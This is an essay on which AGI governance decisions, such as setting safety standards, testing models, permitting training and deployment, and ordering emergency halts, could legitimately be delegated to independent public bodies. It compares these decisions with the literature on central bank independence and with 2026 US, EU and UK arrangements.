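# Which AGI Decisions May Legitimately Be Delegated to Independent Bodies

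## What non-majoritarian bodies are, and what an AGI authority would decide

Every democracy leaves some public decisions to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates, judges rule against ministers, regulators grant and refuse licences, and auditors check the government's accounts. Political scientists call the organisations that make these decisions non-majoritarian bodies, or independent bodies, because their authority does not rest on a majority of votes. People have long argued about which decisions such bodies should make, and the argument now extends to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Suppose a state creates an AGI authority, a public body with power over how developers train such systems, when they deploy them, who may use them and whether other countries share in them. Which of its decisions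 may the state remove from the day-to-day control of elected politicians?

### Delegation and insulation

The concept of a non-majoritarian body goes back to the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who applied it to regulatory agencies. Following Majone, Bovens and Schillemans use it more broadly in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (2020), for public organisations whose central political problem is reconciling independence with democratic accountability. In *The Rise of the Unelected* (2007), Frank Vibert describes bodies that exercise official authority without an elected politician at their head, and that are either deliberately separate from parliaments, presidents and prime ministers or only loosely tied to them.

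*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) gives the most formal definition of a non-majoritarian body. A body qualifies if it has been granted specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and if voters do not directly elect it and elected officials do not directly manage it. This excludes any office under the direct control of ministers and the civil service. An agency with some formal link to a ministry can still count if it is more than a department of the larger organisation.

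That exclusion matters for AI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government examine early versions of their models, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. However expert it may be, the centre is an office inside a department run by a member of the president's cabinet, so on this definition it is ordinary government.

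Vibert sorts unelected bodies into five kinds, and Bovens and Schillemans give examples of each. Service providers include central banks, the BBC and NASA. Risk assessors include the US Food and Drug Administration, regulators include the Securities and Exchange Commission, auditors include Britain's National Audit Office, and appeals bodies include ombudsmen. Courts, which are much older, are also non-majoritarian. Most of the regulators are fairly new. Hanretty and Koop counted almost 500 independent ones in almost 100 countries, across just seven sectors, and governments had set up 85 per cent of them in the 1990s or 2000s.

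Creating such a body involves delegation and insulation, which people often confuse. Delegation is a legislature's grant of decision-making power to another body. The legislature can later change or withdraw this grant. Insulation consists of rules that shield the body from day-to-day political control: fixed terms for its members, limits on dismissing them (the subject of the US Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*), and its own funding. A legislature can do either without the other. It might give broad powers to an agency whose head the president can dismiss at any time, which is delegation with almost no insulation. An audit office is closer to the reverse, since it has strong protection but can usually do little more than publish its findings.

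Thatcher and Stone Sweet put the two together in what they call the zone of discretion:

*zone of discretion = powers delegated to the body − controls that politicians keep over it*

This sum is useful because it separates two ways for a legislature to shrink the zone, although nobody can calculate it with real numbers, as powers and controls have no common unit. The legislature can write a narrower mandate (the objective and powers that the law gives to a body), or it can leave the mandate wide and keep more controls, such as an override, a legal power of elected politicians to set aside the body's decision by an open procedure. The choice should depend on what politicians want. If they want to bind their successors to a policy, they will delegate more and keep fewer controls for use afterwards. If they are unsure what the policy should be and want to keep choosing among options, they will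 keep those controls.

At the far end of the scale Majone places the trustee, a body to which politicians have handed broad authority more or less for good, and which may then govern the very people who set it up. The EU's Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the founding treaties, because the member states can escape its reading only by amending a treaty. When the same court interprets an ordinary EU regulation, the legislature can simply pass a new one. So one institution can be a trustee for some decisions and an agent for others. That is worth remembering for an AGI authority, where it would be easy to argue about "independence" as a single switch. (Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has settled where on the scale an agent turns into a trustee.)

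Formal independence can also be misleading, because a body may be free to make its own rulings but depend on the government for its entire budget. Bovens and Schillemans report a survey of agency heads in seven Western countries, in which nearly all still regarded central government as their most important stakeholder.

### The right to decide and deciding well

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons why politicians delegate power: to make promises credible, to obtain expertise they lack, to leave detailed rules to someone with the time to write them, and to avoid blame for unpopular policies. These reasons explain why delegation happens but don't show that it is legitimate. The fourth, if anything, counts against its legitimacy, because a politician who gives up a decision to avoid blame also weakens voters' control over it.

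A body's legitimacy is its right to decide, which is separate from its performance, or how well it decides. A parliament that passes a foolish budget has performed badly, but it still had the right to pass one. The European Central Bank raises the opposite possibility, that a body can perform well without a clear right to decide. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and financial markets calmed immediately. From 2015 the bank bought bonds and other assets at a rate of 60 to 80 billion euros a month. Bovens and Schillemans think Draghi's remark was decisive in saving the currency, which would be an excellent performance. They also point out that the purchases weakened southern governments' incentive to balance their budgets and put northern pension systems in jeopardy. No elected body could remove the people who made this choice,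 which created very large winners and losers, so one can approve of the result and still doubt that they had the right to decide.

Scholars distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from elections, from throughput legitimacy, which comes from impartial, lawful and technically sound procedure, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Independent bodies lack input legitimacy, and Bovens and Schillemans think they rely most on output legitimacy. Their claim to a right to decide is therefore not fully separate from how well they perform. This works tolerably for a central bank with an inflation target, because anyone can look up the inflation rate. It seems harder for an AGI authority, because one that had averted a catastrophe might have the same uneventful record as one that had never faced a catastrophe.

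### Seven decisions

"Control of AGI" is too coarse a phrase to test against any theory of delegation. It covers at least seven decisions.

1. Setting safety standards: fixing what a developer must demonstrate about a model, and so how much risk the public should bear.
2. Testing models against those standards: finding out whether a particular model meets them.
3. Permitting a large training run: deciding whether a developer may commit the computing power to build a model that does not yet exist.
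4. Permitting deployment: deciding whether a finished model may go into use.
5. Deciding access: settling which people, firms or agencies may use the model, and on what terms.
6. Sharing AGI with other states: giving allies or rivals the model itself, the use of it, or some part of what it produces.
7. Ordering an emergency halt: stopping training or use at once, probably before anyone has the full facts.

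Some of these decisions are similar but require different kinds of judgement. A tester asks a factual question, however difficult, while whoever sets the standard has to decide how safe is safe enough. People can examine a model before deciding whether to deploy it, but they have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to train it. Deployment and access are also easy to confuse. If a regulator found a model safe for general release, someone would still have to decide whether hospitals get it before banks, or whether the army gets a version that nobody else does.

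The decisions on this list differ depending on whether the authority regulates private developers or runs an AGI project itself. A regulator sets conditions and approves or refuses plans, but the firms choose what to build, raise the money and keep the profits. An authority that runs a project has to choose the model's purposes, spend public money on it and decide what to do with the result. In Vibert's terms, the regulator resembles the Food and Drug Administration and the project resembles NASA. A regulator decides on permission to train by ruling on an outsider's application, while a project would be deciding about its own work, perhaps with no independent check. Its decisions about access would also ration a public asset. An argument for insulating the regulator may therefore fail for the project, even if both are called an AGI authority.

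Intermediate forms are also possible. President Trump has floated the idea of a government stake in the leading AI companies (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A government that took such a stake would be regulating companies it partly owned.

### Who decides in December 2026

The United States has no independent AGI authority. Developers make most of the seven decisions themselves, and officials who answer to the president take part largely by agreement.

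The main legal text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, in consultation with other officials, to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in progress counts as covered, work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Press accounts, including O'Brien's, instead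 describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which may come much later.

Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies therefore still decide whether to train and deploy their models, the third and fourth decisions on the list. The order covers standards and testing only for cyber capabilities, and it gives both to one official, who consults others on the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. It also affects access through the choice of trusted partners. It contains no scheme for sharing AGI with other states and no new power to order a halt. These arrangements may not be entirely voluntary in practice, since the administration restricted the release of new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month.

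For Thatcher and Stone Sweet, delegation requires a formal act of public law that moves authority away from elected politicians and the people they manage. None of this qualifies, because an elected president instructed his own subordinates and can revoke the instruction whenever he likes.

Procedure is also a weak point. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government and the companies agreed on a framework at the White House in early August, and that the government kept it private. On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping tests confidential may be defensible where publication would help attackers, but confidential rules are harder to defend because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two developers alike.

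The second text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI broadly. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team is to check that those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator is to check them again. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive all the reports and make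 sure that problems are fixed.

Public officials appear in none of the four layers. The accord uses "independent" to describe the auditor and the board committee, not a public body's distance from politicians. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so the first of the seven decisions stays with the industry. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same article adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the result formalised self-regulation, which seems right.

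On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Because it is a White House task force, it adds to the president's power over AI and puts no decisions beyond his control. Only Congress could create an insulated authority with a statutory mandate, and in mid-September no AI safety bill there had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

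The European Union has gone further towards delegation. Its AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Developers don't need a permit to train a model, but they must notify the Commission when one passes a threshold of computing power. The Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Thatcher and Stone Sweet count the Commission as a non-majoritarian institution, although the European Parliament can dismiss it. An unelected body in the EU therefore already holds legal powers over testing and deployment, and something close to a power to halt.

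The United Kingdom has relied more on agreement. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models that developers choose to make available. In December 2026, several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text.

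## Why governments hand monetary policy to independent central banks

Economists have worked out the argument for independence more fully for monetary policy, meaning control over interest rates and the supply of money, than for any other public decision. There is a respectable argument that even a well-meaning and well-informed government will produce too much inflation if it decides afresh each year what would be best. This gives politicians a reason to give up control of interest rates, even though those rates affect almost everyone's job, debts and savings.

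### The commitment problem

A commitment problem, which economists also call time inconsistency, is a government's incentive to abandon later a policy that it rightly chose earlier. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once there are enough houses, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams. Builders expect it to change its mind once the houses are there, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government made no mistake at any single step, but society ends up with houses and dams when it would have been better off with neither.

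Patents work similarly. Once an invention exists, everybody else would gain from copying it freely, but if the government allowed this, it would soon have too few inventors. In both cases the government does better by binding itself in advance, with a ban on building or a fixed patent life. Kydland and Prescott conclude that this holds generally when people's decisions today depend on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Their argument applies even if the government is well informed and far-sighted, because tomorrow's policymaker has no reason to care how people's forecasts of his choice affected what they did today.

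Inflation fits this pattern because firms and workers agree wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while. If they guessed right, nothing happens to output. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned this into a game between a government and the public. A common textbook version of the game uses output where they used unemployment, and measures the harm to society as a loss:

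*L = ½π² + (λ/2)(y − k)²*

Here π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, and λ is the weight that society puts on output compared with inflation. The constant k is how far above normal society would like output to be. It is positive because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the efficient level. Output moves only when inflation differs from expected inflation, πe:

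*y = π − πe*

The game then has three steps.

1. The public forms its expectation πe and fixes wages accordingly.
2. The government chooses π, taking πe as given. It minimises ½π² + (λ/2)(π − πe − k)², and setting the derivative to zero gives π + λ(π − πe − k) = 0, or π = λ(πe + k)/(1 + λ).
3. The public can do the same calculation, so it expects exactly what the government will choose. Putting π = πe into the equation gives π = λk, and therefore y = 0.

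So inflation is λk, and output is no higher than it would be with zero inflation. Take λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If the government could promise zero inflation and keep the promise, the loss would be 4, all of it from output falling short of what society would like. But if people believed the promise, the government could cut the loss to about 2.7 by choosing inflation of 1.33, which would raise output by 1.33. People foresee this and raise their expectations, which makes the government want still more inflation, until expected and actual inflation both reach 2. At that point, the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. The loss is then 6, compared with 4 if the government had kept inflation at zero as promised.

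The government also cannot solve the problem just by deciding to deliver zero inflation. If people expect inflation of 2, doing so reduces output to 2 below normal and raises the loss to 9.

Barro and Gordon stress that the government in this model wants exactly what the public wants. An approaching election might make the problem worse, but the problem doesn't depend on one. Reputation offers a partial solution, since a government that surprises the public this year will be trusted less next year. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) found that reputation can produce results between those of discretion and those of a perfect rule. The results are closer to discretion when the policymaker discounts the future heavily, as a government that expects to lose office might.

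### A banker with different priorities

Another solution is to give the decision to someone else. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives output less weight relative to inflation than society does. If the banker's weight is b, inflation under discretion is bk instead of λk. In the example, a banker with a weight of 0.25 would deliver inflation of 1, and society's loss would fall from 6 to 4.5. A banker who gave output no weight would deliver zero inflation and a loss of 4, the same as under the perfect promise.

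It looks as if the most single-minded banker is the best. This stops being true once the economy suffers shocks that nobody could foresee when they fixed wages, such as a jump in the price of oil. A central bank can soften such a shock by letting inflation rise for a time, and a banker who cares only about inflation will refuse to. Suppose that a shock takes 3 off output in half of all years and adds 3 in the other half, and that the bank acts after seeing it. With λ and k as before, the model gives these results:

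| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society's) | 2 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 0.14 | 0.56 | −2.6 | 5.96 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |

The best weight here is about 0.14. Rogoff shows that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A government that could commit to zero inflation on average and still respond to shocks would do better than even this banker, reducing the loss to 5.5. Delegation gains credibility by giving up some protection for jobs when shocks hit, and the larger the shocks, the more this sacrifice hurts.

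One refinement is to let the government overrule the central banker at some loss to itself, so that it steps in only for large shocks. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, credit this idea to a 1992 paper by Susanne Lohmann. The idea is an early argument for a statutory override.

### Independence over goals and over instruments

Rogoff's solution raises a question of legitimacy, since somebody has to decide how much less the banker should care about jobs than the public does. Debelle and Fischer address this by separating two kinds of independence. A central bank with goal independence chooses what to aim for, while one with instrument independence chooses how to get there, for example by setting interest rates, but may have to accept an aim that politicians set. Debelle and Fischer recommend instrument independence without goal independence. They think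 elected politicians should decide how far to let output fall in order to steady inflation, and then hold the bank to account for the result.

Most countries blur the distinction between setting a central bank's goal and deciding how to pursue it. According to van 't Klooster's *Central Banks* (2025), the Bank of England is the only major central bank whose government defines its target. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but not what to do when these conflict. The Fed itself decided that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent. Van 't Klooster objects that people who describe central banking as the technical pursuit of a given goal overlook such choices, some of which also affect who gains and who loses. The objection seems right about the Fed. It applies less to the Bank of England,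 although its committee must still judge how quickly to return to the target after a shock.

### The power to print money

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks economists have given only part of the case for central bank independence. In *Unelected Power* (2018) and later writing, he points out that they usually assume a benign government and ask how it could do better. Constitutional theory instead starts from the risk that a government may abuse its power.

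Tucker begins with taxation. Centuries ago the English parliament established that a monarch had to ask it for extra taxes. A president or prime minister who controls the creation of money can pay for spending with new money instead of asking the legislature for taxes, and the resulting inflation will shrink the real value of the government's debt. The people who hold money and government debt bear the cost, as they would with a tax, but no legislature has voted for it. Tucker concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold this power.

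The gold standard used to keep the British government from controlling money on its own, because Britain left gold during wars and crises only with parliament's approval. Tucker thinks voters in a full democracy would not put up with the swings in employment that the gold standard caused, so an independent central bank takes its place. He does not consider the central bank a fourth branch of government, since the legislature writes its mandate and can rewrite or abolish that mandate.

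This argument works even if the inflation bias in the Barro–Gordon model is small. But it applies only to control by ministers. Explaining why a legislature shouldn't set interest rates itself still requires the commitment problem, which would affect a parliament as much as a cabinet.

Tucker also points out that the economists' models mostly assume that whoever receives the power will stick to the rule, without explaining why an official would do so when a minister would not. He argues that central bankers care about their standing with the public and their profession, which depends on hitting the target. This incentive works only if outsiders can tell whether they have hit it, and that requirement is one source of his more general criteria for delegation.

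### Does independence lower inflation?

Industrial countries faced the same rises in oil prices in the 1970s, but their inflation rates differed widely. Prices rose by an average of 4.9 per cent a year in Germany and 5.0 per cent in Switzerland, compared with 12.6 per cent in the United Kingdom and 12.5 per cent in Italy. The German and Swiss central banks were among the most independent in the world.

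*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) looked for the same pattern in 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. It combined earlier scores of each bank's legal independence into a single index and plotted it against economic results. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation, but showed little sign of differing in growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This roughly matches the model's prediction that independence reduces inflation without a lasting loss of output.

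However, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), a Congressional Research Service review, notes that they relied on simple scatter plots, with no controls for other causes and no tests of statistical significance. They also combined years of fixed exchange rates, when central banks had much less freedom, with years of floating ones. Later studies that added controls disagreed with each other. Fuhrer (1997) reproduced the correlation, but independence explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in inflation, and the relationship lost its statistical significance when he controlled for other economic conditions. Campillo and Miron (1997) used only data from 1973 to 1994, controlled for political instability, openness to trade and income, and found a large effect in 18 high-income countries.

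The same review describes research that split independence into its components. In industrial countries, limits on the bank's lending to the government accounted for most of the link between independence and low inflation, while rules that shield the bank's board from politicians had a negligible effect. This fits Tucker's concern about the printing press better than the general case for insulation, and it should worry anyone who hopes to copy the central bank's design elsewhere.

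Independence may also not be the cause of low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both may result from strong opposition to inflation, especially in the financial sector. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, accepts that this matters, but reports in *Central bank independence* (2026) that most studies that address causation still find an effect, though often a smaller one. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but his reading of the literature seems fair.

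Whether independence works also depends on a country's politics. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, expected reform to matter most where constraints on politicians were moderate, because inflation is usually already low under strong constraints and rulers can ignore the law under weak ones. In 1995 Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation the bank's only objective. By November 2008 annual inflation had reached an estimated 89.7 sextillion per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010). Acemoglu and colleagues found that the data broadly fit their prediction, but they had difficulty distinguishing weak constraints from moderate ones and warn that their results are correlations.

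They also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one tool use another more. Colombia's central bank became independent in 1991 and inflation fell, but government spending rose as a share of the economy. In the 1970s, a president short of support could order the central bank to provide easy credit. In the mid-1990s, another president in trouble had to rely more on public-sector wages and military spending.

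The broadest recent study is more favourable to independence. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and allows for the slow pace at which inflation changes. It estimates that moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of its index of central bank independence eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. Most earlier work found the larger effect in rich countries, so it is probably not settled which group benefits more. I put more weight on the general direction of the evidence than on any one of these numbers.

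### Political pressure on independent banks

Delegation may only move the commitment problem, because a government that can't keep a promise about inflation may also break a promise to leave the central bank alone.

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about 10 per cent faced political pressure in an average year. Banks with strong legal independence often faced it too, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. According to Binder's own summary of the data, politicians wanted looser policy in more than 90 per cent of cases. Politicians can also influence policy through appointments. Nagel cites work by Ioannidou and co-authors, who found that the choice of central bank governors has become more political since 1980 even as the laws protecting the banks have grown stronger.

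*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) estimates the economic effects of such pressure. Drechsel went through US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, including 160 by Richard Nixon and 6 by Bill Clinton. Because a president may contact the Fed just for advice, Drechsel built his estimates around late 1971, when Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before an election. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade, with little sign of any gain in output.

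This is close to the Barro–Gordon result in real data. Drechsel identifies pressure partly by a rise in prices, so the initial direction of the effect is an assumption, but its size, its persistence and the lack of a gain in output are findings. He got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

President Trump's attacks on the Fed since early 2025 have had a somewhat different effect. Nagel describes research by two of his bank's economists, Frankovic and Karau, on how markets reacted to Trump's posts and to press reports. Yields on government bonds fell, as expected if investors foresaw lower interest rates. But share prices and the dollar also fell, gold rose, and market measures of expected inflation did not increase. Investors seem to have worried less about inflation than about the soundness of American institutions, a harm that the original models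 leave out.

### Why monetary policy was a favourable case

Four features of monetary policy made it unusually suitable for an independent body. Other candidates, including the seven AGI decisions, can be compared with it on the same features.

- Its aim is widely agreed. Hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation, and Kydland and Prescott assumed an agreed objective from the start. People agree much less about how many jobs to risk for the sake of stable prices, which is why the distinction between goals and instruments matters.
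- Outsiders can measure success often. Statistical offices usually publish inflation every month. Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks partly because they could judge the reform by one number, whereas most economic reforms have much vaguer aims.
- Errors are mostly reversible. A committee that sets interest rates too low can raise them at a later meeting. The correction may cost people their jobs, but average inflation in 18 industrial countries did come down, from 9.7 per cent in the 1970s to 3.2 per cent in the 1990s.
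- The temptation is known in advance. Politicians nearly always want looser money, so a legislature knows which way to lean when it designs the bank. Rogoff's remedy depends on this, because appointing someone with the opposite bias helps only if one knows which way the original bias runs.

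## The view that only narrow, measurable and broadly agreed tasks may be delegated

Monetary policy suited an independent body partly because people broadly agreed on its aim and anyone could measure the result. Several scholars generalize from such reasons and argue that a democracy may legitimately give a task to an unelected body only if the task is narrow and its objective is agreed and measurable. They hold that elected politicians must keep the large choices about values and about who gains and loses. They disagree about how many tasks meet these conditions.

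### Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution

Majone developed his version in the 1990s, in reply to the complaint that the European Union has a "democratic deficit". *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) breaks this complaint into five claims: that national ministers escape their own parliaments when they make decisions in Brussels, that the European Parliament is too weak to make up for this, that elections to it are really about national politics, that voters find the EU remote and hard to understand, and that the EU therefore adopts policies that most voters in many member states do not support. The obvious remedy is to give elected majorities more power.

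In a 1998 article on the standards by which to judge the EU, Majone argued that the right standard depends on the task. An efficiency-oriented task aims to make people better off overall, without choosing whom to favour. The pure case is a Pareto improvement, which benefits some people and harms nobody. According to Follesdal and Hix, Majone thinks that regulation consists of such tasks, because it exists to correct market failures. His examples include common product standards and health and safety rules. Redistribution is different because one group gains what another loses. The EU's farm subsidies, for instance, are mainly a transfer from taxpayers and consumers to farmers.

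Majorities must settle questions of redistribution because experts have no correct answer to find. Science cannot establish how much taxpayers owe to farmers in the way that an engineer can discover which plug design causes the fewest fires. When interests conflict and each person has an equal claim to be heard, a vote is a fair way to decide, and the losers can try again at the next election.

Majone argues that majorities should not control regulators whose tasks are efficiency-oriented. A majority in control would steer decisions towards whatever suited it at the time, at the expense of the minority and of its own long-term interests. A task that could have benefited everybody would become another contest over who gets what. He therefore thinks that a directly elected Commission, or one dominated by the European Parliament, would make the EU less legitimate.

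This reply to the charge of a democratic deficit depends on a precise and narrow mandate. If the law gives a body one aim that nearly everyone has reason to want, the legislature has already made the political choice, and outsiders can check whether the body did what the law required. The remaining faults are procedural, and Majone's remedies for them are more open decisions, review by courts and ombudsmen, better expertise, protection for minority interests, and closer scrutiny by parliaments and the press. The reply fails if the mandate is vague, because the body then has to choose its own aims.

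### Blinder's case for delegating more

Alan Blinder, in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), started from similar considerations and reached a bolder conclusion. He had worked on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. At the White House, discussions of a policy's merits soon turned to which interest groups would oppose it and how it would sound to voters, whereas people at the Fed argued almost entirely about the merits. He often defended the Fed's independence in public, and he began to worry that his arguments applied just as well to taxation, health and the environment.

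He proposed three criteria for deciding whether a policy belongs with politicians or with technocrats.

- Whether the decision turns mainly on technical expertise or on value judgements. Nobody would want scientists to set the law on abortion or capital punishment, although both questions have scientific aspects.
- Whether it needs a long time horizon. Politicians who look only as far as the next election will undervalue policies whose costs come first.
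- Whether its effects are general or particular. Monetary policy affects most people in roughly similar ways, whereas a clause in the tax code or a trade agreement helps or harms an identifiable group.

The last criterion posed what he called "a genuine dilemma". Interest groups do the most damage when a decision has particular winners and losers, which is a reason to take it away from politicians. But such decisions also need the most value judgements, and that argues for letting politicians make them.

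Blinder's way around the dilemma was to split the decision between Congress and an independent tax authority, an idea he sketched without quite recommending. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how much to redistribute. The authority would then work out the details, either under limited powers of its own or as a package that Congress had to accept or reject whole. Congress had already used this kind of package vote to close military bases. A commission drew up the list, and members could vote only on the whole list, so none could save just the base in their own district.

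He also set conditions that would keep such a body democratic. Congress must grant the power and be able to take it back. Elected politicians must choose the body's basic goals and appoint its leaders, who must honestly explain their actions to the public. The political authorities must also be able to reverse a decision in extreme circumstances.

### A model of politicians and bureaucrats

Blinder relied on his experience of two workplaces. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), derive similar conclusions from a difference in incentives. They assume that politicians and senior bureaucrats are equally able and equally self-interested, but that politicians want to be re-elected while bureaucrats want professional peers and future employers to think well of them.

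In the model, a policymaker produces an outcome

*y = θ + a + ε*

where θ is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows θ in advance, not even the policymaker, and outsiders see only y. Effort is costly to the person who makes it. The bureaucrat gains from every improvement in the outcome, because a better result always makes him look more able. The politician needs only to do as well as voters would expect from an average challenger, and gets nothing for doing better than that. Each of them works until the cost of a little more effort, C′(a), equals what it brings him:

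*bureaucrat: C′(a) = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)*

*politician: C′(a) = 1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))*

Here σθ² measures how widely ability varies between people, and σε² measures how much luck varies. The bureaucrat's expression is the share of the variation in results that comes from ability. When that share is high, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat has more reason to work for one. The politician's expression reflects the chance that slightly more effort would tip the election. When ability varies widely, that chance is small because most elections are not close.

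Suppose that the cost of effort is ½a², so that effort equals the right-hand side of each equation, and let σε be 1:

| Spread of ability (σθ) | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Politicians do better at tasks that most people could manage if they tried, while bureaucrats do better at difficult technical tasks, where some people are much more able than others. The directions of these results do not depend on the arbitrary assumption that holding office and having a good professional reputation are worth the same, but the levels do.

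When luck affects results more, outsiders find it harder to judge performance. In the model, both policymakers then work less hard, and there is no general reason to prefer either. Poor measurement alone is therefore not an argument for keeping a task with politicians.

Measurement becomes more important when there are several tasks, a case Alesina and Tabellini treat in a draft, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2005), and in the published version, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008). Suppose voters change their minds about which of two tasks matters. The law has to define the bureaucrat's mission in advance, so he may go on working at a task voters no longer care about. The politician switches at once, because voters judge him by how satisfied they are. Delegation is therefore safe when public preferences are well known and stable. Alesina and Tabellini use this to explain why countries often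 delegate monetary policy but hardly ever foreign policy. Where there is a commitment problem, however, the bureaucrat's fixed mission is an advantage over the politician's flexibility.

#### Compensating the losers

Politicians can also compensate people whom a policy harms. In the draft's example, most people want a new highway, but it would damage the property of people along the route. A bureaucrat might build a better road than a politician would. If he is told to maximize total benefit, he will count the damage, but he has no reason to pay the owners and probably no power to. In the model, a politician who needs votes from both groups fully compensates the losers out of the winners' gains. But he also works less hard, because failing at any one of his tasks could lose him the election however well he does the others.

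Majone thinks delegation does no democratic harm when the policy leaves nobody worse off. Compensating the losers can make a policy meet that condition, but a body that can't tax, spend or trade one policy against another can't arrange the compensation itself.

The model's result on pure redistribution is more surprising: voters who don't yet know which group they will be in prefer a bureaucrat to a politician. Alesina and Tabellini imagine a cake to be divided among three voters. A politician needs two votes, so he gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. His supporters don't know whom a challenger would favour, so they expect an average of only a third of the cake if they replace him. He can therefore keep their votes even if the cake is a third smaller than they expected, so he works less hard. A bureaucrat instructed to divide the cake equally doesn't have this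 leeway.

Voters may change their minds if nobody can write or enforce the instruction to be fair. The bureaucrat's division is then arbitrary, and cautious voters would prefer a politician, who at least provides for two people out of three. The model therefore supports the rule that nobody should delegate redistribution without a clear formula, which is weaker than Majone's rule. India's independent Finance Commission divides revenue among the states by set criteria such as poverty. Stuti Khemani compared it with a second commission that includes politicians and found that the independent commission's transfers matched the stated aims of equity more closely.

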